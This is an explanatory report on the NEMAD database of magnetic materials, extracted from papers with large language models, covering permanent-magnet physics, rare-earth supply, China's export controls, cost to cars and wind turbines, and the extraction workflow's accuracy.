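# The NEMAD database and the search for rare-earth-free permanent magnets for electric vehicles

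## What makes a magnet permanent, and why rare earths are used

The Northeast Materials Database (NEMAD) contains 67,573 entries on magnetic materials. Each entry gives a material's composition and some of its experimentally reported properties, chiefly the temperature at which its magnetic order disappears. Three researchers at the University of New Hampshire built the database using large language models to extract this information from scientific papers. In *Northeast Materials Database (NEMAD)*, Itani, Zhang and Zang (2024) pointed to its many compounds without rare earths as a possible source of new permanent magnets. The rare earths are 17 metals, the 15 lanthanides plus scandium and yttrium, and the magnets in most electric-car motors contain some of them. Suman Itani, the lead author, hopes the database will speed the discovery of magnets that reduce dependence on rare earths and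 make electric vehicles and renewable energy cheaper (Potier, 2025, *UNH Researchers Harness AI to Discover Magnetic Materials*).

### Order, direction and the hysteresis loop

Atoms of iron, cobalt, neodymium and some other elements have a magnetic moment, which comes mostly from electrons in unfilled shells. In a ferromagnet such as iron, the moments of neighbouring atoms point in the same direction and add up. In an antiferromagnet such as nickel oxide, they point in opposite directions and cancel, so the material produces no useful field even though every nickel atom has a moment. The cheapest commercial magnets are ferrimagnets, in which the opposing moments are unequal and only partly cancel.

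Heat disturbs magnetic order. A ferromagnet loses this order completely above its Curie temperature, and an antiferromagnet does so above its Néel temperature. Kiel University's *Ferromagnetic Materials* lists Curie temperatures of 1043 K for iron, 292 K for gadolinium and 88 K for dysprosium, and Néel temperatures of 525 K for nickel oxide and 116 K for manganese oxide. A magnet weakens well before it reaches its Curie temperature, so a motor designer needs a material whose Curie temperature is far above the motor's operating temperature.

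Magnetization is the magnetic moment per unit volume. It reaches its maximum, the saturation magnetization Ms, when all the moments point the same way. Physicists usually multiply Ms by the magnetic constant μ0 and quote the result in tesla. University of Birmingham's *Magnetic Materials* gives 2.15 T for iron and 1.59 T for Nd2Fe14B, the main compound in neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets. Iron has the higher saturation magnetization, but a lump of iron is a poor permanent magnet because, left alone, it divides into small regions called domains. Their magnetizations point in different directions and largely cancel outside the metal.

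Iron lacks the kind and amount of magnetic anisotropy that a permanent magnet needs. In a crystal with a single easy axis, turning the magnetization away from that axis by an angle θ takes roughly K1 sin²θ of energy per unit volume. The anisotropy constant K1 measures how strongly the crystal resists this rotation, and useful values are of the order of a megajoule per cubic metre. A cubic crystal like iron's has several equivalent easy axes with low energy barriers between them, so researchers looking for permanent magnets start with hexagonal or tetragonal structures.

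A hysteresis loop is a plot of a material's magnetization against the applied field. A strong field first brings the material to saturation. The magnetization that remains when the field returns to zero is the remanence, and the opposing field needed to bring that magnetization to zero is the coercivity. If the field keeps alternating, the curve closes into a loop. The loop is wide for permanent magnets and narrow for soft magnetic materials, such as the steel in a motor's core, whose magnetization changes easily with the field.

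Every magnet produces a field that opposes its own magnetization, weakly in a long bar and strongly in a flat plate. Steel magnets therefore once had to be bars or horseshoes. Trinity College Dublin's *Modern Magnets* credits Daniel Bernoulli with inventing the horseshoe magnet in 1743. Designers could use other shapes only once they had materials with high coercivity.

### The compound and the finished magnet

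Curie temperature, saturation magnetization and anisotropy follow from a compound's composition and crystal structure, so any good sample of Nd2Fe14B has nearly the same values. Remanence, coercivity and energy product (the usual measure of a magnet's strength) are properties of the finished magnet and depend on how it was made.

A perfect single crystal of a rare-earth magnet compound would be useless as a magnet, because once the magnetization flips at one point, the reversal spreads through the whole crystal (Coey, 2020, *Perspective and Prospects for Rare Earth Permanent Magnets*). Manufacturers therefore mill the alloy into grains a few micrometres across, align the grains in a magnetic field and sinter them (fuse them by heating) into a dense block. Thin layers of other material between the grains make it harder for a reversal to spread.

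The theoretical upper limit on coercivity is the anisotropy field, 2K1/(μ0Ms), and no real magnet comes near it. In *Micromagnetics of rare-earth efficient permanent magnets*, Fischbacher, Kovacs and colleagues (2019) simulated a block of 64 Nd2Fe14B grains, each about 60 nanometres wide, and added one imperfection at a time. The limit for their material was 6.7 T. Slight misalignment of the grains lowered the coercivity to 4.77 T, and a weakly magnetic layer between the grains cut that by a third. The magnet's own opposing field reduced it by about 0.3 T and thermal agitation by another 0.2 T, leaving about 2.6 T, or about 40% of the limit. Real materials tend to do worse. Coey writes that a new compound usually takes many years of work to reach 20–30%.

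Two laboratories can correctly report very different coercivities for the same composition, because coercivity also depends on grain size and heat treatment. NEMAD has a column for coercivity, but the list of columns that Itani and colleagues published in 2024 includes none for grain size or heat treatment. *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys* (2026) used 1,736 records from the database to train a model on coercivity, and its working file also had no microstructure, treatment history or measurement temperature.

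### The energy product and the hardness parameter

A magnet acts on its surroundings through the field outside it. The energy in that field depends on the product of the magnetic flux density B and the opposing field H inside the magnet. The maximum value of this product is called the energy product, (BH)max, and is measured in kilojoules per cubic metre.

Its upper bound takes only a few lines to derive. For a uniformly magnetized piece, the opposing field has the size N·Ms, where N is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on shape. The flux density is then μ0(1 − N)Ms, and the product of the two is μ0N(1 − N)Ms². This is largest when N is one half, so

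(BH)max ≤ μ0Ms²/4.

The best shape is a flat block about twice as wide as it is high, and many modern magnets look like that. For Nd2Fe14B, with μ0Ms = 1.61 T, the calculation runs

(BH)max ≤ (1.61 T)² / (4 × 4π × 10⁻⁷ T·m/A) ≈ 516 kJ/m³.

Coey gives a bound of 515 kJ/m³. The Birmingham value of 1.59 T would lower it to 503 kJ/m³, so the uncertainty in the magnetization hardly matters. A finished magnet also contains some non-magnetic material. *Prediction on Properties of Rare-earth 2-17-X Magnets Ce2Fe17-xCoxCN* (2020) follows a common convention and reduces the magnetization by 10% to account for this. Because the bound depends on the square of the magnetization, the figure for Nd2Fe14B falls to about 418 kJ/m³.

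By the same formula iron would reach 920 kJ/m³. It never does, because the bound applies only if the magnetization holds steady against an opposing field of at least Ms/2, and iron's collapses long before that. So a second number has to accompany the first. The hardness parameter compares the anisotropy energy with the magnetic energy that works against it:

κ = √(K1/μ0Ms²).

The rule that κ should exceed 1 is empirical, but Fischbacher and colleagues explain it. Soft defects in a grain can reduce the coercivity to a quarter of its theoretical maximum. For this reduced coercivity to exceed Ms/2, K1 must exceed μ0Ms², which is equivalent to κ > 1. Materials with κ above 1 count as hard, those between 0.1 and 1 as semi-hard, and those below 0.1 as soft. Semi-hard materials can still make magnets, but only in favourable shapes and with a much lower energy product.

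For Nd2Fe14B, μ0Ms² is 2.06 MJ/m³. With an anisotropy constant K1 of 4.9 MJ/m³, κ is √(4.9/2.06), or 1.54, which matches the value in *Ab Initio Magnetic Properties of Rare-Earth Lean Nd-based Hard Magnets* (2023), a master's thesis. K1 is the less certain input. Fischbacher and colleagues used 4.3 MJ/m³, which gives a κ of 1.44, but the compound is clearly hard with either value. For iron, μ0Ms² is 3.68 MJ/m³ and K1 is only about 0.05 MJ/m³, so κ is about 0.1, on the border between soft and semi-hard.

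Magnetization is in the formula's denominator, so a compound with more of it needs more anisotropy to stay hard. A high κ alone doesn't guarantee a useful magnet. Coey's example is haematite, a common iron oxide. Its tiny magnetization lets it pass the test easily but makes it useless as a magnet. He also requires μ0Ms to be at least 0.4 T, a threshold he admits is arbitrary.

### What neodymium adds to iron

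Pure rare earths are unsuitable as magnets for a car because none of the lanthanides is ferromagnetic at ordinary room temperature; gadolinium comes closest. They become useful when combined with iron or cobalt in the same crystal.

Iron supplies most of the magnetization of Nd2Fe14B, and neodymium supplies most of the anisotropy. Neodymium's 4f electrons, which lie deep inside the atom and take little part in chemical bonds, produce this anisotropy through a mechanism described in *Quantum Theory of Rare-Earth Magnets* (Miyake and Akai, 2018). The cloud of 4f electrons is not quite spherical, so the electric field of the surrounding atoms gives it a lower energy in some orientations than in others. Spin-orbit coupling, a strong interaction between the electrons' spin and their orbital motion, ties the atom's magnetic moment to the orientation of the cloud. The neodymium moments are also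 coupled to the iron moments, so an opposing field can turn the magnetization of the whole crystal only by turning the 4f clouds away from their low-energy orientations.

Spin-orbit coupling is about 0.5 electronvolts for the 4f electrons and roughly a tenth of that for the 3d electrons that make iron magnetic. The 3d electrons' interaction with the lattice also suppresses most of their orbital motion. SmCo5, a compound of cobalt and the rare earth samarium, has 20 times the anisotropy of pure cobalt, according to *Rare-earth/transition-metal magnets at finite temperature* (2018), and still has a Curie temperature of 1020 K, compared with 1360 K for cobalt.

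The choice of rare earth depends on the crystal structure. Neodymium's 4f electron cloud is flattened along the direction of its orbital moment, while samarium's is elongated. As a rule of thumb, a structure that gives one of them a single easy axis forces the magnetization of the other into a plane, where it can rotate freely, making the material useless as a permanent magnet.

The roles of iron and neodymium overlap more than textbooks suggest. Iron produces the effective field that keeps the neodymium moments in order. Bouaziz, Patrick and Staunton (2023), in *Crucial role of Fe in determining the hard magnetic properties of Nd2Fe14B*, calculated this field to be around 700 T, while fits to experiments give 450–520 T. Both figures are far higher than any steady laboratory magnet can reach. Iron also contributes anisotropy directly, and its share grows with temperature because the neodymium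 moments lose their order faster than the iron moments. Miyake and Akai estimate that the rare earth raises the anisotropy by about 50% at working temperature, and by much more at low temperatures.

This leaves limited room for magnets without rare earths. In *Practical Aspects of Modern and Future Permanent Magnets*, McCallum, Lewis and colleagues (2014) surveyed compounds that rely on 3d electrons alone and found anisotropy constants of about 1 MJ/m³, around a fifth of the 5 MJ/m³ of Pr2Fe14B, the praseodymium relative of the neodymium compound. Heavier metals also have strong spin-orbit coupling, and iron-platinum reaches 6.6 MJ/m³, but platinum is too expensive to use by the kilogram in cars.

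### Dysprosium and terbium for hot motors

*Calculated Curie temperatures for rare-earth permanent magnets* (2018) gives the Curie temperature of Nd2Fe14B as 585 K, little more than half that of iron. (Fischbacher and colleagues give 558 K, but Coey and the Birmingham table support the higher figure.) The magnets in a hybrid car's motor run at about 450 K, or 177 °C. At that temperature they have lost much of their anisotropy, and with it much of their coercivity, while the motor's coils still produce fields that can demagnetize them.

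The usual remedy is to replace some of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium. These heavier rare earths have a larger total angular momentum, because their spin and orbital parts add up instead of opposing each other, and this strengthens the anisotropy. However, they reduce the magnetization, because their moments point opposite to those of the iron. Fischbacher and colleagues report that magnets with about 10% dysprosium by weight can keep a coercivity above 1 T at 450 K, and McCallum and colleagues report a dysprosium content of up to 12% in grades for 220 °C.

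Manufacturers have since learned to use less dysprosium and terbium. Magnetic reversal tends to begin at the surface of a grain, so they can diffuse these elements along the grain boundaries and magnetically harden only the outer layer of each grain. Making the grains finer also reduces the amount needed.

### The four commercial families

New magnets are mostly compared with four existing kinds. The magnetization values in the table come from the University of Birmingham, except for the 1.61 T used above, and the remanence and coercivity values come from lecture notes at Aalto University. Curie temperatures come from Birmingham and from Fischbacher and colleagues. The energy products are for commercial grades and come from McCallum and colleagues' review, though individual magnets can fall outside the ranges.

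| Magnet | μ0Ms of the magnetic phase (T) | Curie temperature (K) | Remanence (T) | Coercivity (kA/m) | Energy product (kJ/m³) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrite (barium or strontium iron oxide) | 0.48 | 723 | 0.4 | 300 | up to 32 | Weak; loses coercivity in the cold |
| Alnico (iron-cobalt needles in aluminium-nickel) | about 2.4 | about 1240 for iron-cobalt | over 1 | 50 | 40–80 | Easily demagnetized |
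| Samarium-cobalt (SmCo5, Sm2Co17) | 1.14–1.25 | 1020–1190 | 1 | 1,600 | 160–255 | Expensive; needs samarium and cobalt |
| NdFeB | 1.61 | 585 | 1–1.4 | 1,000–3,200 | 240–360 | Loses coercivity when hot; corrodes |

Of the two families without rare earths, alnico has too little coercivity and ferrite has too little magnetization. A remanence of 1 T corresponds to about 800 kA/m, so alnico would need a coercivity near 400 kA/m to use its magnetization fully, but it has only 50 kA/m. Its anisotropy comes only from the elongated shape of its iron-cobalt needles, which Coey calculates limits κ to about 0.7. Ferrite has enough coercivity for a magnet of almost any shape, but its magnetization is less than a third of that of Nd2Fe14B. Because the upper bound on energy product is proportional to the square of the magnetization, ferrite's is lower by a factor of eleven.

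### What a replacement must do

Jami, Bhagat and Bhattacharya (2025), in *Data-driven high-throughput search...*, set minimum thresholds for a strong magnet compound of 1 T for magnetization, 550 K for Curie temperature and 1 MJ/m³ for uniaxial anisotropy. A compound that only just met them would have a κ of 1.12 and an energy product of at most 199 kJ/m³, well under half the bound for Nd2Fe14B. Researchers would call it a gap magnet, which is a magnet that falls between ferrite and NdFeB. An anisotropy of 1 MJ/m³ keeps κ above 1 only up to a magnetization of 1.12 T, and a compound with Nd2Fe14B's magnetization of 1.61 T would need twice that anisotropy.

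The following list combines these thresholds with the practical demands described by Coey and by McCallum and colleagues. A computer can help with the early items, but the later ones need a laboratory and then a factory.

1. The compound must have ferromagnetic order, or ferrimagnetic order with a large remainder, and a Curie temperature above 550 K. More is better for a magnet that works at 450 K.
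2. Its saturation magnetization must exceed 1 T, and must come close to 1.6 T if it is to match NdFeB in the same volume.
3. Its crystal must be non-cubic with a single easy axis, and K1 must be at least 1 MJ/m³ and large enough to bring κ above 1.
4. Its elements must be plentiful and cheap. Coey's limit for a gap magnet is one dollar per joule of magnetic energy, which counts against many proposals that contain bismuth or gallium.
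5. The compound must form in bulk and survive processing. Sm2Fe17N3, a samarium-iron nitride, has excellent magnetic properties but decomposes at about 600 °C, too low for sintering, and so has reached the market only in weaker bonded magnets.
6. Somebody must find a grain structure that turns the anisotropy into coercivity, in a solid block and not just a thin film or powder, and at the 150–200 °C of a traction motor.
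7. The finished magnet must resist corrosion and mechanical shock, keep its strength for more than ten years in a vehicle, and suit an affordable industrial process.

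## Supply and price figures behind the case for replacing rare earths

Suman Itani hopes that new magnets will reduce dependence on rare earths, make electric vehicles and renewable energy cheaper, and strengthen manufacturing in the United States. All three hopes come from one sentence in a news release that the University of New Hampshire published on 3 November 2025. The paper had appeared in the journal *Nature Communications* in October, after a first version went online in 2024. The story spread more widely in February 2026, when the website ScienceDaily reissued the release.

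Potier, who wrote the release, called rare earths "expensive, imported, and increasingly difficult to obtain". She did not name China, but many readers will have thought of it because China had announced its broadest export controls on rare earths so far on 9 October. Trade and price figures are enough to test her description and Itani's reasons, which do not depend on how good the database is.

### China's share at each stage

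Physical scarcity is a weak argument for replacing rare earths. Chelikowsky, Xia and colleagues, in *AI and Quantum Simulations for the Discovery of Rare Earth Free Magnets*, warned that the world may not have enough neodymium or dysprosium for the wind turbines it needs, but reserves of rare earths as a group are large. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, puts them above 85 million tonnes of oxide worldwide and mine output in 2025 at 390,000 tonnes, enough for more than 200 years at the present rate. The margin for any one metal could be narrower, because nearly half of mine output is cerium and lanthanum, which magnet makers hardly need, and dysprosium is much less abundant than neodymium. Still, the market has not been short. Supply has grown faster than demand for the past decade, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements*.

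The problem is where the work happens. Rare earths occur mixed together in the same ores and are chemically so alike that refiners need long chains of solvent tanks to separate them. Other plants then turn the separated oxides into metals and alloys, and magnet makers mill, press and sinter the alloys. For the four metals that matter most in NdFeB magnets (neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium), the IEA gives these Chinese shares of world output in 2024:

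- 60% of mining
- 91% of separation and refining
- 94% of sintered magnets, the kind in car motors and wind turbines

Johnston puts China's share of mining in 2025 higher, at 69% (270,000 of 390,000 tonnes). She counts all the rare earths and uses China's official quota as its output. China's share of refining has started to fall. New projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia brought it down to 85% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026).

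Magnet making has recently become the most concentrated stage. In 2005 China made about half of the world's sintered magnets and Japan made nearly all the rest. Japan's share is now around 5%. A country that opens a rare-earth mine today therefore still has to send its ore or separated oxides abroad, usually to China, to be made into magnets. A magnet without rare earths would avoid rare-earth mining and separation, which is the best argument for looking for one.

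### The export controls of 2025

On 4 April 2025 China began requiring export licences for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, including their compounds, metals and magnets. Magnet exports fell sharply in April and May. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggled to find supplies, and some, which the IEA does not name, slowed or temporarily stopped production. China eventually granted licences and export volumes recovered within months, but buyers kept paying extra for magnets from other countries.

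Neodymium and praseodymium were not on the list, although they make up most of the rare-earth content of a motor magnet. The April rules affected carmakers because heat-resistant magnet grades contain dysprosium and terbium. Some magnet makers responded by switching to holmium, another heavy rare earth. In October China added holmium to the list, along with erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium.

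The October rules also covered equipment for milling, separating and refining rare earths. From 1 December 2025, a company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to trade parts that contained Chinese rare earths, or that it had made with Chinese rare-earth technology, even within its own country. The threshold was a rare-earth content of 0.1%, which would have included a large share of the world's cars, because even a petrol car has a few hundred grams of magnets in its sensors, speakers and small motors.

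China suspended the October rules for one year in November 2025, after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The suspension never covered the April rules, so exporters still need licences for dysprosium and terbium (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)). By December 2025, however, China had begun to give selected exporters general licences that cover more than one shipment.

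The IEA estimates that the October rules, if China enforced them fully, would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk, over $3 trillion of it in the car industry. This is best read as an upper limit on direct losses. The IEA counted the full sale price of every product that contains rare-earth magnets, so a car missing one window-motor magnet counts as a whole lost car. It also assumed that China would grant no licences and that nobody would find a way around the rules. The events of April 2025 were much milder, with some stoppages and then a recovery. Even so, the production that depends on rare earths is worth roughly a thousand times the yearly market for the metals, which is about $6.4 billion. These figures support Itani's first reason for replacing rare earths, which is to reduce dependence.

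### Neodymium, dysprosium and terbium

Rare earths differ greatly in their supply problems. The average oxide prices in the table come from Johnston's summary and, for dysprosium and terbium, from Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026). The latest prices are Chinese export prices from SMM (2026), a metals price service.

| | Neodymium | Dysprosium | Terbium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxide price, 2022 ($/kg) | 134 | 382 | 2,050 |
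| Oxide price, 2024 ($/kg) | 56 | 257 | 812 |
| Oxide price, 2025 ($/kg) | 73 | 239 | 1,010 |
| Oxide price, 25 February 2026 ($/kg) | 172–202 | 302–352 | 1,147–1,237 |
| On China's April 2025 control list | No | Yes | Yes |

Neodymium is easier to find outside China than the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium. Mountain Pass in California and Mount Weld in Australia already mine it at scale. Dysprosium and terbium come mostly from clay deposits in southern China and Myanmar. Myanmar mined more than 40% of the world total in 2024, largely through an informal industry in Kachin State, and sent it to China for refining. Local troubles closed the border at the end of 2024, which disrupted supply without any export control. The United States imports all the heavy rare earths it uses.

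Chinese domestic prices also understate what foreign buyers pay. The IEA found that in spring 2026 dysprosium and terbium cost around five times as much in Europe as on the Chinese domestic market. The export price of neodymium more than tripled between 2024 and February 2026.

A carmaker worried mainly about licences might therefore get most of the relief it wants from an NdFeB magnet without dysprosium or terbium. Removing these two elements is a much smaller step than inventing a new magnet compound, and manufacturers have already made some progress. After an earlier Chinese restriction in 2010, when some prices rose as much as tenfold, Japan's government and industry worked together to reduce their use of rare earths, and the country's total demand for them is now 30% below its 2010 level. However, the licence list can grow, as the magnet makers who chose holmium found out, and only a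 magnet with no rare earths is safe from every future version of it.

Grain-boundary diffusion, the dysprosium-saving technique described earlier, is also hard to set up outside China. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) identifies only one equipment supplier outside China, and its equipment reportedly costs more than ten times as much as Chinese equipment.

### The magnet's share of a car's price

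Magnet-based designs made up over 86% of the electric-car motor market in 2024, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *How many rare earths are needed to produce EV motors?*. Estimates of the amount of magnet in each car vary widely. The IEA gives 2–4 kg per traction motor. The consultancy Thunder Said Energy found an average of 1.5 kg per vehicle and up to 4 kg in some models, and the trade magazine Fuels & Lubes reported the International Renewable Energy Agency's range of 2–5 kg. Benchmark counts only the rare earths, estimating 1–2 kg of neodymium-praseodymium alloy and 50–200 g of dysprosium per motor.

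Some of this spread is real, because motors differ and some cars have two. The totals disagree more seriously. The IEA attributes 9% of the world's demand for magnet rare earths to electric-car motors, which comes to about 8,000 tonnes a year. With 17 million electric cars sold in 2024, that is just under half a kilogram of rare earths per car, or about 1.5 kg of magnet. Benchmark's total for the same year is 37,000 tonnes. Measuring oxide instead of metal changes such figures by only about 15%, so at least one of these totals must be badly wrong, or they must count different things. If the IEA's total is closer, a rare-earth-free magnet for traction motors alone would remove less than a tenth of present demand, though the IEA expects the motors' share to double by 2030.

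For the cost of a car, 3 kg of magnet is a reasonable middle value. NdFeB is a little under one third rare earth by weight, so the magnet contains just under 1 kg of it. Suppose that 100 g of this is dysprosium and the rest is neodymium and praseodymium. Oxides weigh more than the metals they contain, so the magnet maker starts with about 1 kg of neodymium-praseodymium oxide, which averaged $69 per kilogram in 2025, and 0.12 kg of dysprosium oxide:

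1.0 kg × $69/kg + 0.12 kg × $239/kg ≈ $98.

The IEA estimates that rare earths account for around 40% of the cost of a magnet. On that estimate, an electric car's magnet costs about $245, including about $100 for the rare earths. The magnet is 0.6% of the price of a $40,000 car, and the rare earths alone are 0.25%. At February 2026 prices, the rare earths would cost about $225 and the magnet about $370, still under 1% of the car's price. Paying five times the 2025 price for dysprosium would add about $115 to a European manufacturer's cost per car.

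The IEA calculates an even smaller effect than the roughly $200, or 0.5%, estimated above. It finds that a tripling of rare-earth prices would raise the cost of a car by 0.1%, or $40 on a $40,000 car. This figure is for "a car", not specifically an electric one, so it may be an average that includes petrol cars, which contain a few hundred grams of magnet.

The claim that replacing rare earths would make electric vehicles cheaper is therefore weak. Even a free, perfect substitute would save carmakers only a few hundred dollars per car, and a real one would save less because it costs something to make. A substitute that made the motor less efficient could even raise the cost of the car, because the car would need a larger battery for the same range. The IEA estimates that 1–2 kg of magnet rare earths in a motor can save 60–80 kg of lithium, nickel and cobalt in the battery. A few hundred dollars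 does not buy much extra battery, so gap magnets, which are weaker than NdFeB, could cost carmakers more than they save.

Rare-earth prices matter much more to a magnet maker, for whom rare earths are 40% of costs, than to a car buyer. They are also a poor guide to the cost of a shortage, because a carmaker whose line stops for lack of a $245 magnet loses the sale of the whole car, at least for a while.

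### Wind turbines

Magnets matter more in wind power than in any other renewable technology. A large permanent-magnet generator can turn at the speed of the blades, so the turbine doesn't need a gearbox, a frequent source of breakdowns. This is especially valuable at sea, where repairs are expensive. Fuels & Lubes reported that three quarters of new offshore turbines and just under half of new onshore ones used permanent magnets in 2018.

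The IEA calculates that the 57,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets China exported in 2025 would be enough for 6,400 offshore turbines, or about 8.9 tonnes each. New offshore turbines are typically 12–15 megawatts, so this is roughly 600–750 kg per megawatt. Each turbine contains about as much magnet material as 3,000 electric cars. Onshore turbines with gearboxes and smaller generators need far less per megawatt, and many have no permanent magnets.

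At the car magnet's 2025 cost of about $82 per kilogram, the 640 kg of magnet needed per megawatt costs about $52,000. If an offshore wind farm costs $4 million per megawatt to build, magnets are 1.3% of that. The share is about twice as large as in a car, but too small for a new magnet to make wind power noticeably cheaper. Size and weight matter less in a turbine than in a car, so a somewhat weaker magnet might be easier to use there, but the generator would have to be bigger and the tower would have to support the extra weight.

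### American manufacturing

The United States has plenty of rare-earth ore but is weak in the later stages of production. Its mines produced 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, second only to China. In 2024 the country exported 37,500 tonnes of ores and compounds, most of a year's production. Exports fell to 14,000 tonnes in 2025 as American plants doubled their output of compounds and metals to 8,900 tonnes. But consumption grew even faster, and the share met by net imports rose from 53% in 2024 to 67% in 2025.

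With a magnet made from iron and other common elements, an American manufacturer could avoid the production stages in which it depends most on foreign refiners. The new magnet would not by itself create an American magnet industry. If it were sintered, the factory would still need strip casters for the alloy, presses that align the grains and people who know how to run them. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* lists casters and presses among the equipment that few companies outside China supply. Magnet makers in Ningbo and Texas would also have equal access to a compound that New Hampshire physicists describe in a journal. China's existing factories, with their scale and network of suppliers, might well be the first to produce it cheaply.

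The stronger link to manufacturing is through the factories that buy magnets. The IEA estimates that the suspended October rules would put more than $1.5 trillion of yearly US production at risk. Even a small fraction of that is worth more than any magnet industry is likely to be. But a rare-earth-free traction motor wouldn't be enough to protect a car factory, since the same car has rare-earth magnets in dozens of minor parts. Some of those parts may be able to use a weaker magnet long before a traction motor can.

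Governments and companies are spending on quicker ways to reduce the dependence. MP Materials in the United States and Neo Performance Materials in Estonia both started magnet plants in 2025. The US government lent $150 million in August 2025 for a plant to separate heavy rare earths at Mountain Pass, and in November it approved a $465 million loan for a Brazilian mine rich in dysprosium and terbium. New mines take about eight years on average to open. The IEA expects existing and announced projects outside China to mine over 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year by 2035, but to refine less than 40,000 tonnes and turn only about 18,000 tonnes into magnets. It expects annual demand outside China to reach about 60,000 tonnes by then. If the projects keep to schedule, it projects China's share of refining will fall to 70% by 2035. Closing the remaining gaps would take around $60 billion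 of investment over the decade, and refineries cost from 20% to more than 150% more to build outside China. Recycling will come later, because most of today's magnet scrap is factory waste in China and the first large generation of electric cars is still on the road. The IEA estimates that recycling could reduce the need for newly mined material by up to 35% by 2050.

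## How the database was extracted from papers, and how accurate it is

Physicists have measured tens of thousands of magnetic compounds, and one of them might make a better rare-earth-free magnet than ferrite. But the measurements are spread across more papers than anyone can read. NEMAD is a database of these measurements, extracted automatically from the papers. Its usefulness depends on how many of its entries are correct, how much it misses, and whether it includes the properties that a permanent magnet needs.

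The database has two published versions. The first, from September 2024, has 26,706 entries, and Itani and colleagues published it with their workflow, their list of fields and an accuracy check. The September 2025 revision has 67,573 entries and includes new results from models trained on them. An accuracy figure for the smaller version may not hold for the larger one.

### From a keyword search to plain text

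The team searched journal websites for the words "ferromagnetic", "anti-ferromagnetic", "Curie" and "Néel". A script collected about 40,000 DOIs, the permanent identifiers of scientific articles. (Itani and colleagues give a figure of more than 50,000 on a poster about the same version.) The articles came from one publisher, Elsevier, mostly as XML files, which label an article's title, paragraphs and tables. A second script converted the files, including the tables, into plain text.

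The 2024 version drew on papers from one publisher. Itani and colleagues suspect this is why antiferromagnets make up only about a third of it, since research on magnetic oxides often appears elsewhere, such as in the journals of the American Physical Society. Those journals also publish a lot of work on ferromagnets, so the database probably misses some ferromagnets too.

### The first workflow

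The team had already built an extraction tool. Zhang, Itani and colleagues (2024), in *GPTArticleExtractor*, tried it on 22,120 articles from the *Journal of Magnetism and Magnetic Materials*. Language models could then take in only a limited amount of text, and OpenAI charged by the token (a word or part of a word), so the team sent the models selected passages instead of whole articles:

1. GPT-3.5, a cheap model, received each title and abstract and judged whether the article was a research study about materials.
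2. A program cut each remaining article into chunks of 500 tokens and turned every chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The team wrote separate questions about the compounds, their transition temperatures, their crystal structure and their space group (the symmetry of the crystal). The program turned each question into a vector and picked the five chunks with the most similar vectors.
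4. GPT-3.5 answered each question from its five chunks.
5. GPT-4, which cost 30 times as much per token, combined the answers with the title and abstract into one structured record.

The tool picked out 4,639 articles, and the team checked the results by hand. Only 44.5% had both a transition temperature and structural information. Another 35.9% had one or the other, 2.8% came from purely theoretical papers and 16.8% were irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues give the accuracy as 83.2%, but this counts everything except the irrelevant records, even the theoretical ones they threw away. The finished database had 2,035 entries.

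Itani and colleagues found two more weaknesses when they used the workflow for NEMAD. When an article reported on several materials, the five chunks sometimes left out important ones. The models also had difficulty with formulas that contain a variable, such as Fe₂₋ₓCoₓB, which represents a series of related compositions.

### From a sentence to an entry

Suppose that a paper contains the following sentence, which is invented, as are its numbers: "For Fe₂₋ₓCoₓB with x = 0.2 and 0.6, the Curie temperatures are 1000 and 940 K, and the annealed powders have coercivities of 150 and 420 Oe at 10 K." (The oersted, Oe, is an older unit of magnetic field, and 10,000 Oe correspond to 1 T.)

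In the first workflow, a chunk could end partway through this sentence. Even if it didn't, GPT-3.5 answered the questions about compounds and temperatures separately. GPT-4 then had to work out from the two answers that 940 K belonged to x = 0.6.

For NEMAD, the team switched to GPT-4o, a newer model that could accept much more text, and gave it the whole article except the introduction and the references. Leaving out the introduction probably also kept out many results that belonged to other research groups. The instructions included an example of the output format, and the model returned a list with a separate set of properties for each composition. From the invented sentence it should produce two entries:

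| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Fe₁.₈Co₀.₂B | Fe₁.₄Co₀.₆B |
| Curie temperature | 1000 K | 940 K |
| Coercivity | 150 Oe | 420 Oe |
| Experimental | Yes | Yes |
| Source | DOI of the paper | DOI of the paper |
| "Annealed powders" | No field | No field |
| "At 10 K" | No field | No field |

The crystal structure would come from another part of the paper. Both entries would stay in the 2024 version, which kept a composition only if it had a transition temperature.

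### Entries and distinct compounds

Different papers often report on the same compound, so NEMAD has more entries than compounds. To train one of their models, Itani and colleagues combined the 26,706 entries of the 2024 version with 11,389 non-magnetic materials. The combined set had 28,168 unique entries, of which about 16,800 were magnetic compositions. If the ratio stayed the same, the 67,573 entries of the 2025 version would represent about 42,000 compositions. Not all of these are separate discoveries, since the two iron-cobalt borides in the example count as two compositions.

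The larger version also seems to have a looser inclusion rule. According to *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys*, NEMAD kept a composition if it had at least one reported magnetic property or transition temperature. A compound with only a reported susceptibility would qualify, so some of the growth since 2024 may consist of entries with no Curie temperature.

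Only a small part of the database is relevant to motor magnets. The 2024 version has 11,923 distinct ferromagnetic compositions. About half have Curie temperatures below 300 K, so they are not ferromagnetic at 27 °C. About 22%, or some 2,600, have Curie temperatures above 600 K, but these include compounds with rare earths and many that are already familiar.

### What the entries record

The 2024 version has fifteen fields:

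- chemical composition
- Curie, Néel and Curie–Weiss temperatures
- crystal structure, lattice structure, lattice parameters and space group
- coercivity, magnetization, magnetic moment, remanence and susceptibility
- the DOI, and whether the article was experimental

(Physicists obtain the Curie–Weiss temperature from a material's behaviour above its ordering temperature. It indicates how strongly the moments interact, and whether they favour parallel or opposite directions.)

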